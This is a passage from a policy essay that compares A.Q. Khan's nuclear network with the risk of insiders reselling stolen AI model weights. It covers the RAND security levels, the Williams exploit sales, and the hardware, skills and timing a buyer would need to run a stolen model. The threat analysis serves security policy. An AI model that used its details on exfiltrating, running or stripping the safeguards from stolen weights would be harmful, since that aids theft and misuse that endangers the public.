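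The shredding did not even remove every copy in Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Ministers refuse to release nuclear-bomb file* reported that the cabinet had made copies before it destroyed the originals, while Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reported that the federal prosecutor's office found copies in its own archives at the end of 2008. These included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, along with papers on enrichment. The cabinet decided to destroy these too, but the justice ministry did so only after a court had convicted the Tinner family in 2012. Getting rid of the files took the government about five years, even though it controlled the building they were in.

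By destroying the files, Switzerland damaged the trial and may also have lost the best evidence of who else had the designs. A computer can keep traces of when its owner copied a file and where he sent it, and those traces may be gone unless the IAEA or American intelligence recorded them first.

Nobody can say how many copies of the network's designs remain. Inspectors could check centrifuge parts against orders and delivery notes, and physical documents sometimes gave a clue that others were missing. The microfiche plans that Libya had bought from another middleman in the 1980s were stored in two boxes whose numbers were not consecutive, so inspectors suspected that there were other boxes. Copying a digital file leaves no such gap, and members of the network, who worked in several countries, had copied centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai. In mid-2002 they sensed that intelligence agencies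 were closing in and began shredding documents and deleting emails, according to The New World's *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme*, an article by Greg Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, and the writer Tom Arms. This did not remove the copies already sent, and it destroyed some of the records of who had received them.

### Libya: the equipment left, the uranium stayed

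Other governments could remove physical goods when the customer agreed. In early 2004 the United States took Libya's centrifuge equipment to America by air and sea. The bomb drawings also left Libya, and in 2008 the IAEA reported that they were stored abroad under its seal. Uranium hexafluoride that the Soviet Union had sent in 1985 also left in 2004. But the 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger stayed at Sabha in southern Libya, where inspectors confirmed the contents of the drums.

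Libya gave inspectors more access than its agreements required and let them interview its scientists, but the agency could not fully reconstruct a secret two-decade programme that had left few records. It judged much of Libya's account "not inconsistent" with its findings, which it defined as having too little information to confirm a statement but no credible information against it. Libya's engineers kept whatever they had learned, but they had never completed a cascade.

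### Iran: from bought drawings to its own machines

Iran kept its purchases and learned to make them itself. It installed thousands of IR-1s, its version of the P-1, at Natanz, and later developed the IR-2m, based on the P-2, and more productive machines such as the IR-6. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but it broke down after Washington withdrew in 2018. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

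Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again, and satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. The heavy fighting wound down in April, but inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites.

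Donald Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Nobody outside Iran can confirm this. In its report of June 2026 the agency said it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the uranium stockpile. In February 2021 Iran had already shut inspectors out of the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so it may have spare machines that inspectors have never counted. The attackers could destroy plants and kill scientists, but Iran had been making its own centrifuges for two decades and no longer depended on the drawings it had bought in Dubai.

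One plant shows how little the inspectors know. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been attacked too. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location that November, or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats thought it was in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA had already seen regular traffic around the entrance to those tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent.

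In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The case concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had not explained. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the referral was the first in twenty years. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quoted the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier.

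Iran has let inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant, but it argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). But Grossi had told the agency's board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

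### North Korea: a plant on show, then several

In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a new hall at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges and was already producing low-enriched uranium. Hecker saw the rows of machines but could not confirm that they were running.

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. In June 2025 Grossi told the agency's board that the North was putting up a building at Yongbyon that resembled its enrichment site at Kangson (UN News, 2025). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) described a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant. Builders started it in mid-September 2026, and it looked complete from outside by late October. Analysts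 also believe there is an enrichment site at Kusong. Photographs show the size of the buildings, but not how many centrifuges are inside or whether the machines still resemble Khan's.

### Would they have managed without Khan?

Iran's first working centrifuges descended from Khan's designs, but Iran had decided to acquire enrichment technology before it met his associates, and it might have found another way to get it. His role in Iran's programme may therefore have been less decisive than The New World suggests when it calls him the father of the Pakistani, Iranian, North Korean and Libyan weapons programmes and draws "a direct line" from the papers in his briefcase in 1975 to Israel's strikes on Tehran.

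R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that determined states do not need a supplier like Khan. He reviewed the history of centrifuge programmes and found that most of the countries that succeeded had little or no foreign help, and that some relied on small teams with modest equipment. In his view, a simple centrifuge good enough for a weapons programme is within reach of many countries that have never tried to build one, and they hold back mainly because they do not want the bomb or cannot organise the work. If he is right, export controls do less to prevent proliferation than governments believe, and Khan's sales changed less than the scandal made it seem.

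Iran's slow start supports Kemp, because its engineers took about twelve years to get from Khan's drawings to a working machine. They might have done as well starting with something simpler. Libya's case supports him too, because an expensive order could not make up for its lack of engineers.

However, Libya also poses a problem for Kemp's argument. Its government had plenty of money and a foreign centrifuge expert's help for about a decade, but failed to get a single machine running. Many of the countries that built centrifuges unaided had strong industries, so their success is weak evidence of what Libya, or even Iran, could have done alone in the 1980s. Khan's drawings also spared Iran some research. A team working alone may spend years on designs that fail before it finds one that works. Albright and Hinderstein point out that Iran ordered components in quantity in the mid-1990s, which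 showed that it had settled on one design and was ready to assemble a pilot plant.

Even if Iran would eventually have succeeded without the network, a five-year delay could have changed what other governments knew and what they could negotiate. Inspectors might have found a laboratory at Natanz in 2003 instead of a plant under construction. But a home-made programme would have bought less abroad, so it might also have stayed hidden for longer.

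Kemp's argument about centrifuges does not cover warheads. Albright and Hinderstein judged that the warhead design found in Libya was too big for Libya's missiles but appeared to fit North Korea's Nodong and Iran's Shahab-3, and would have been highly useful to both countries. Both countries deny receiving it. If either did, the design may have saved that country as much work as the centrifuges did, or more.

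Libya got almost nothing that worked from its purchases. Iran's probably saved it some years, though nobody can say how many, and it has no known bomb. North Korea is the only one of the three with nuclear weapons, but it had a plutonium programme before it bought from Khan, and analysts believe that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. Khan's machines and coaching probably helped it considerably with uranium enrichment, which gave it a second source of bomb material that is easier to hide and expand than plutonium production.

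### Terrorist buyers

No public evidence establishes that the network sold anything to a terrorist group. Albright and Hinderstein report that Khan travelled to Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, which raised the suspicion that he or his associates had offered nuclear help to al-Qaeda, but they treat this as an open question. Khan could have had other reasons to visit a neighbouring country whose government Pakistan supported until late 2001.

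Al-Qaeda did meet another Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had run Pakistan's enrichment project before Khan took it over. After leaving the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission in 1999, Mahmood founded a charity that worked in Taliban-ruled Afghanistan. In August 2001 he and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, another retired scientist, met Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. Officials later said that bin Laden asked about nuclear weapons and suggested that he had access to some nuclear material, and that Mahmood told him it would not make a bomb. George Tenet wrote in his memoir that Mahmood had also drawn a rough sketch of a bomb. Pakistan detained the two scientists that autumn, after the September 11 attacks, but never put them on trial. The United States froze their assets in December.

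Mahmood and Khan belonged to the same small community of scientists, and comparing them helps in judging why no sale by the network to terrorists has come to light.

Lack of skill is the explanation with the most evidence. Al-Qaeda had no enriched uranium and no means of making any, and Libya's failure shows how little a centrifuge order helped a buyer without an industrial base. A weapon drawing would have been of little use without the material. Pakistani officials said that Mahmood did not know how to build a bomb. This is plausible because his career had been in reactors and enrichment, but the officials also had an interest in playing the meeting down. The protection was partly an accident of nuclear technology, since someone who bought a stolen AI model would need computers to run it, but nothing as scarce as enriched uranium.

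Price is only a partial explanation. Libya's $100 million order was far beyond al-Qaeda's means, since the 9/11 Commission estimated that the group spent about $30 million a year before September 2001. But Khan's middleman had asked Iraq for only $5 million for a bomb design, and files cost almost nothing to copy, so a rich group could have afforded drawings. Mahmood seems to have gone to Afghanistan out of religious conviction, and no large payment to him has come to light.

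There is little direct evidence that Khan chose not to sell to terrorists. He is not known to have turned such a buyer away, and his sales to governments that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism do not suggest many scruples. He did have reasons to prefer governments. They could pay for years of equipment and service, while a bomb that terrorists built from Pakistani drawings could have brought retaliation on Pakistan. Mahmood, who had less to lose and seems to have acted from conviction, was willing to talk to the kind of customer a businessman would avoid.

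Detection is the least convincing explanation. American and British agencies might have noticed an approach from al-Qaeda once they had people inside the network, but they knew much less about it in the 1990s and never identified the fourth customer. Pakistan detained Mahmood about two months after he had met bin Laden.

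## 2025 and 2026: hacking tools sold by an insider, and the threat to AI model weights

Khan's associates sold drawings, machine parts and, towards the end, computer files. The closest parallel involving only software is the case of Peter Williams, an Australian executive who sold eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025. His employer, Trenchant, belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris and makes such tools only for the US government and selected allies. Williams had earlier worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, about two and a half years after he began selling its tools.

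Prosecutors charged Williams on 14 October 2025 with two counts of stealing trade secrets. The first count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) covers seven secrets taken between April 2022 and June 2025, and the second covers one more, taken that summer. He pleaded guilty on 29 October. Each count carried up to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Prosecutors asked for nine years. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. That is longer than almost any member of Khan's network served.

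Williams's contracts promised him a little over $4 million in cryptocurrency, but court papers confirm only that he received more than $1.3 million. The judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and his luxury goods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Officials often quote a $35 million loss to the company, a figure that began as Williams's own estimate for just two of the tools. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent $10 million in compensation. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed, so outsiders cannot judge which figure is closer to the actual loss.

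Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts, so financial need does not explain them well. Prosecutors said he wanted a better lifestyle and a bigger home, while his lawyer and family spoke of depression and money troubles.

### How Williams sold the tools

*Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, by Kim Zetter in Zero Day, reconstructs the sales from court papers. In April 2022 Williams approached the broker under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell a first tool for about $240,000. He signed a separate written contract for each later sale, the largest for $2 million. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one case Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

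These terms dealt with the problem that had stopped Khan's middleman in Iraq in 1990, when Iraqi scientists could not tell a real offer from a trap. The Russian broker could test the goods before paying, so it did not need to know who John Taylor was, and it may not have known. The support payments resemble the technical help that Khan's laboratory offered its customers. Hacking tools need such support because they stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw they exploit. A stolen AI model would fall behind newer models, but its buyer could run it for years without further help from the seller.

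### How investigators caught him

Trenchant did not notice the thefts for two and a half years. In October 2024 it learned (from the FBI, according to Zero Day) that a foreign broker had some of its software. It began an internal inquiry and had Williams supervise the person conducting it. The inquiry found no break-in to the isolated network where Trenchant kept its code, and faulted only a former employee who had misused a device. Although its business was computer security, Trenchant had repeated Pakistan's mistake of letting Khan vouch for himself and his closest deputies.

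The FBI ran its own investigation and interviewed staff, including Williams. In February 2025 the company suspended another employee and later dismissed him. A colleague told him that the company suspected him of leaking tools, which he denies. Prosecutors say that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame. In June Williams signed a contract for another $500,000 and sent the code to the broker, shortly before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. In August the agents confronted him with their evidence, and he confessed at once.

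The investigation started because the stolen hacking tools turned up abroad, not because the company's security raised an alarm. Buyers use such tools on other people's devices, where researchers and intelligence agencies may find them. A stolen AI model run in private would leave much less evidence.

### Where the tools went next

Williams had no control over his tools once he had sold them. Zero Day reported in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) that he told the FBI he had recognised code he had written and sold in the hands of a South Korean broker. He then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

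On the day of his sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian broker, which trades as Operation Zero, and on its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Treasury said the firm had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (MeriTalk, *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*), but did not name the user. The State Department added sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that this was the first use of the law. The sanctions freeze assets under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the firm.

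Williams's lawyer argued that the broker also had commercial customers and that prosecutors could not show Williams knew or intended that it would resell to the Russian government. This argument is weak, because the broker advertised itself as a supplier to the Russian government. The lawyer also said that Williams had sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm. Khan similarly assured General Beg that the centrifuges he sent to Iran were outdated. Both sellers had an interest in judging the danger to be small.

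Google traced another hacking kit through three users during 2025: a customer of a surveillance company, then a suspected Russian espionage group, then criminals operating from China. Google does not know how the kit passed between them but thinks there is an active second-hand market. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Nobody has shown that the kit spread through Williams's sales. The case still shows that a hacking tool made for one government can reach spies and then criminals within about a year.

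### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found no confirmed, documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none has come to light since. In the autumn of 2026, the Reuters journalist Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases were known, which differs slightly from saying there were none.

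The difference may depend on whether a leak counts as theft. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of a Mistral model. In both cases the developer had handed over the files, and whoever leaked them apparently gave them away rather than selling them.

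Spies and insiders have taken other things from AI companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to benefit China. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, consultants who advise the US government on AI, said in 2025 that they had learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre that resulted in the theft of intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report* names neither the company nor what it lost, so the incident can't count as a theft of weights.

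The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A developer that lost its weights would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and its government might want to watch the thief, as American intelligence apparently preferred to do with Khan. The developer might also not know about the theft. Trenchant learned of its losses only when its tools appeared on the market, and a state that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to sell it.

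### Distillation and stolen accounts

American complaints about Chinese AI companies mostly concern distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company's model picks up some of the rival's abilities, but the company never obtains the rival's weights. The rival can see the questions and close the accounts sending them if it realises their purpose.

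OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many such cases and named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies responsible. Anthropic said in February 2026 that these two and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July the White House's science adviser said that Moonshot might have run a large covert platform for distilling American models, according to a release by the House Committee on Homeland Security. In September a US advisory named six Chinese firms over distillation.

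In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China jointly concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees, which want Washington to fund and promote American alternatives, also found that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train. It is hard to measure how much of the progress comes from distillation, because Chinese developers also do their own research. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which American businesses already use widely, so distilled abilities can reach anyone who wants them without an insider selling anything.

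The science adviser also accused Moonshot of training models on advanced computer systems it was not authorised to obtain. This alleged offence concerns American controls on chip exports and is different from copying another company's model.

Criminals also steal access to models that stay on the developer's servers. They collect passwords or access keys that customers exposed by accident, then use the models at the customers' expense or resell access. Sysdig, a security company, estimated in 2024 that a single stolen account could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day. Microsoft sued one such group and in February 2025 named four members, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said they had sold access to its AI services, with instructions for making harmful images. Other resellers run many false accounts for customers in places where a developer does not do business. Anthropic,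 which does not sell Claude in China, found that one reseller had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Illicit buyers are therefore paying for discounted or forbidden access to hosted models, and no comparable trade in stolen weights has come to light. Hosted access makes sense for most of these buyers because it is cheap, requires no special chips and gives them the newest model, whereas a private copy is expensive to run and soon out of date.

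A group planning an attack would have more reason to want a private copy, because the developer could not monitor it or shut it off. The present trade is therefore a poor guide to what the few most dangerous buyers would want, though it suggests that a seller of weights would find few customers among ordinary criminals.

### RAND's scale and the ratings of December 2026

In 2024, the American research institute RAND published a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Each security level (SL) is defined by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop. The sizes and budgets given for attackers are rough guides.

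| Level | Strongest attacker it would probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
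| SL5 | The same services' highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The ratings estimate how well the companies would resist an attack and do not mean anyone has stolen their models, as Newmoney's *Financial Times* notes.

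A developer at level 3 should be able to keep out most people who would steal a model for money or for a terrorist group, but it should not expect to stop a serious effort by the intelligence services of China or a few other states. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The ratings therefore show the same gap that Anthropic accepted in its 2025 rules, with states as the most likely thieves.

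Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said that it had invested heavily in securing its weights, acknowledged that it needed to invest more against advanced state attackers, and called for cooperation with government. OpenAI said that security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

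Anthropic had already admitted much the same in an August risk report, acknowledging that its security measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. If that is right, a thief could choose among several companies, and one developer's improvements would protect only its own models.

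Rosen said that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the weights. All of this would slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The Williams case most directly supports limiting employee access. Trenchant already kept its code on an isolated network, but Williams was a manager with permission to use that network and could still steal the code.

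The weights have also become more valuable to steal. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. American officials added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. But a government that wants to read other countries' messages now has a reason unrelated to AI research or commerce to steal a model.

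### Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their model weights, and details of their defences.

Khanna wrote that China could wipe out America's lead in AI if it stole an advanced model, while theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. By that reasoning, theft by a non-state group would be worse, though it is also less likely. Alper reported that the five companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

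## Could insiders in a state that stole AI weights sell them on?

A group that could never break into OpenAI or Anthropic might still get one of their models if a state stole the weights and an insider in that state sold a copy. For such a sale to end in mass casualties, the insider would have to obtain a complete copy, find a buyer and deliver the files, and the buyer would have to be able to run the model and want to use it to kill many people. Khan's history is good evidence that an insider can deliver a stolen secret to a buyer. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because all his known buyers were governments and the one that paid most could not use what it bought.

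### The theft and the insider's copy

Khan already had access to the Urenco designs when he offered his services to Pakistan, and an employee of an AI company could make the same offer to a foreign government.

Pakistan is a poor guide to what would happen with stolen weights, because the states most likely to steal them are large powers with strong intelligence services, which probably watch their own staff more closely than anyone watched Khan. Even these services can lose secrets. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the American National Security Agency, and North Korean hackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers around the world. Nobody has explained in public how the tools got out.

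A state that steals weights also has to share them to get much use from them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, expects China to want unreleased American models most of all. It lists military work, hacking and AI research as uses, and says Chinese companies could distil smaller, cheaper models from a stolen one. These uses involve different institutions, and each one that receives the files has staff who could copy them. Pakistan, by contrast, kept most of its centrifuge work in one laboratory.

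A careful state could keep the weights on a few machines that only a few people can access, and let everyone else use the model only by sending it questions. RAND recommends something similar to developers, since most users do not need to read the whole file. The state would then know who could have copied the weights, and anyone tempted to sell them would know he was one of a few suspects. A state in a hurry might skip such controls, as Pakistan did.

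Khan was hard to replace because a customer like Libya needed his suppliers as well as his drawings. A copy of a stolen model is nearly a finished product, so a system administrator could sell one without Khan's rank or industry contacts. But the administrator would also lack Khan's protection. Musharraf was reluctant to put a national hero on trial, whereas an unknown administrator in a large authoritarian state could expect a very long prison sentence or worse.

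### Why an insider would sell

A state that stole a model would usually be worse off if insiders resold it. A military or an intelligence service gains most from a model that its rivals do not have, and a buyer who used the model clumsily might reveal the theft. Pakistan's own bomb would have worked just as well if Libya had built one, so Khan's sales mainly damaged his government's reputation and its relations with Washington. A state that has stolen weights therefore has a stronger reason to guard them than Pakistan had to guard its centrifuges. That reason is weaker for a model already on public sale, because the developer's customers can use it too and the thief mostly gains freedom from the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

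The insider does not bear the state's loss, however. Khan kept selling after Pakistan had allied itself with Washington, when discovery would have hurt his country badly. Greed is enough to explain many such sales, and Williams, the Trenchant manager, sold the company's tools while earning a large salary. Khan's other motives are harder to imagine in a system administrator, who would win no public honor for copying a file and has no rival laboratory to outdo.

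Some insiders might release the weights out of conviction rather than for money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people in AI organisations may do this because they believe everyone should have access to the technology. An engineer in a state that had stolen a model could believe the same. He could publish the files online without finding a buyer, and terrorists would get them along with everybody else. Publication would also alert the developer and the state that stole the model, whereas a private sale might stay hidden for years.

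Someone selling stolen weights can copy them for a second customer at almost no cost. Khan could do this only with drawings. His stock of old centrifuges ran out, and he had to organise workshops on three continents to fill Libya's order. Without the expense of manufacturing, a seller of weights could accept customers whom Khan would have ignored, including poor governments and private groups.

Each new customer still brings a risk. Iran and Libya both told inspectors about their suppliers, and a buyer who pays $50,000 can betray the seller as easily as one who pays $5 million. A sensible seller would therefore approach rich buyers first and stop early. But buyers can make copies too. Williams discovered that a broker had code he had written, though he had never sold it to that broker. Once someone else has a copy, the seller can no longer keep the price up or decide who gets the model, so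 a greedy seller might sell quickly and widely while he could.

### One drive against thirty containers

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on a single portable drive, and larger models can too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in about half a byte each. That comes to roughly 1.4 terabytes, and the chip maker AMD gives the size of the saved weights as about 1.56 terabytes.

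Libya's order would have filled more than thirty containers like the five taken off the BBC China. Delivering it required a freighter, false papers and warehouses in Dubai, all of which investigators could find. Customs officers would be unlikely to find a single drive holding stolen weights, and the seller might not need to ship anything physical.

| | Libya's centrifuge plant | A stolen model the size of Kimi K3 |
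|---|---|---|
| What the seller delivers | About a million parts | About 1.56 terabytes of files |
| Cost of supplying a second customer | Another million parts | Close to nothing |
| What the buyer has to add | Rotors, uranium gas, engineers | Eight or more advanced chips, power, somebody who can set up the software |
| How long the goods stay worth buying | More than twenty years | Months, unless open models cannot match it |

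An insider may find it harder to find a buyer than to deliver the weights. Khan had dealt with his European partners for a decade before they found him customers, and he was famous enough that a government might believe an offer made in his name. Even so, Libya turned him down in 1984 and Iraq suspected a trap in 1990. An unknown official would have to approach strangers, some of whom might work for the CIA. Williams solved this problem by going to a broker who openly bought hacking tools. No similar broker for stolen weights is publicly known, but those who buy hacking tools might take them.

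### What the buyer needs to run the model

A buyer of stolen AI weights would need computer chips to run them, as Libya needed rotors for its centrifuges, but chips are much easier to get. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to run Kimi K3 efficiently, but it states no minimum. AMD ran the model on eight of its own chips, or about 195 gigabytes of weights per chip. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running it on sixteen older Nvidia chips in two machines.

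The difference between eight chips and 64 matters less to a small group than to a company, which needs to answer thousands of customers at once at a low price per answer. A group of ten people could accept slow answers and a machine that was idle most of the day. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sections of the network, at a time. This reduces the calculation required but not the memory, because the machine has to keep all the sections in memory.

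A machine with eight chips of this class typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, well under one per cent of what Libya paid Khan. Most small terrorist groups cannot spare that much, but a rich one can. Export controls would make the chips harder to buy in some countries, and a group that rented them would have to hide its purpose from the company that owned them.

The skill needed to run a model is also easier to acquire. Libya's engineers needed practical skill that no document contained, whereas people who run open models publish detailed instructions. To save others time, the user with sixteen Nvidia chips listed what had and had not worked, including a program that failed because of a memory bug.

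A stolen model might come without such help. Kimi K3's design caused problems for the usual method of storing earlier work for reuse, so Moonshot wrote new code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A buyer of a secret model with an unusual design would need the developer's own software or someone able to write a substitute. The seller would have to include the software, as Khan included technical advice, but software is as easy to copy as weights, and a competent engineer could probably deal with the rest. The chip requirement also falls quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

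### How long stolen weights stay worth buying

Khan sold old technology. He read the German G-2 papers in late 1974, and 22 years later, in 1996, his network gave Iran drawings of the P-2, which was based on the G-2. Libya ordered thousands of P-2s after September 2000, about 26 years after Khan had seen the papers. The designs were still worth buying because nobody was giving away better ones.

AI developers give some models away. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Twenty-two years is 66 times as long. Four months may understate the difference, since the gap in Epoch's capability score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

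Other measurements give longer gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, though it concedes that open models may look worse than they are because hosting companies run them badly. If the argument is right, Epoch's four months would be closer to eight.

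The useful life of a stolen copy is roughly the time open models need to catch up, plus any time between the theft and the model's public release, minus the time the sale takes. Khan's second deal with Iran took about five months, from the first meeting in August 1993 to the first delivery in January 1994. Five months is a reasonable guess for weights too, because although files need no packing or shipping, an insider still has to find a buyer and win their trust.

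| Illustration (all figures in months) | Open models catch up after | Stolen before release by | Sale takes | Copy beats free models for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's average lag | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hacking, upper end of the measured lag | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, with an earlier theft | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| An ability that open models never acquire | No limit | 0 | 5 | No limit |

If Epoch's average holds, the buyer would get a model no better than one he could download for free. Resale therefore adds risk mostly in the months before open models catch up, and in any abilities where they don't. The buyer's copy would still work after those months, but by then anyone could get the same abilities from an open model, whether or not a state had stolen anything.

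An average gap in months can hide large differences in particular skills. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart. The testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of a web browser that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best closed models achieved it for about twenty flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

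The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. It is about right for a stolen copy, because a thief would switch the safeguards off too. The difference on the V8 flaws is larger than one would expect from a four-month lag, and a buyer interested in that skill would have had a reason to pay for a stolen copy.

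### What would widen the gap

The gap between open and closed models depends partly on decisions that developers and governments have not made yet. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change. It adds that its result does not show whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

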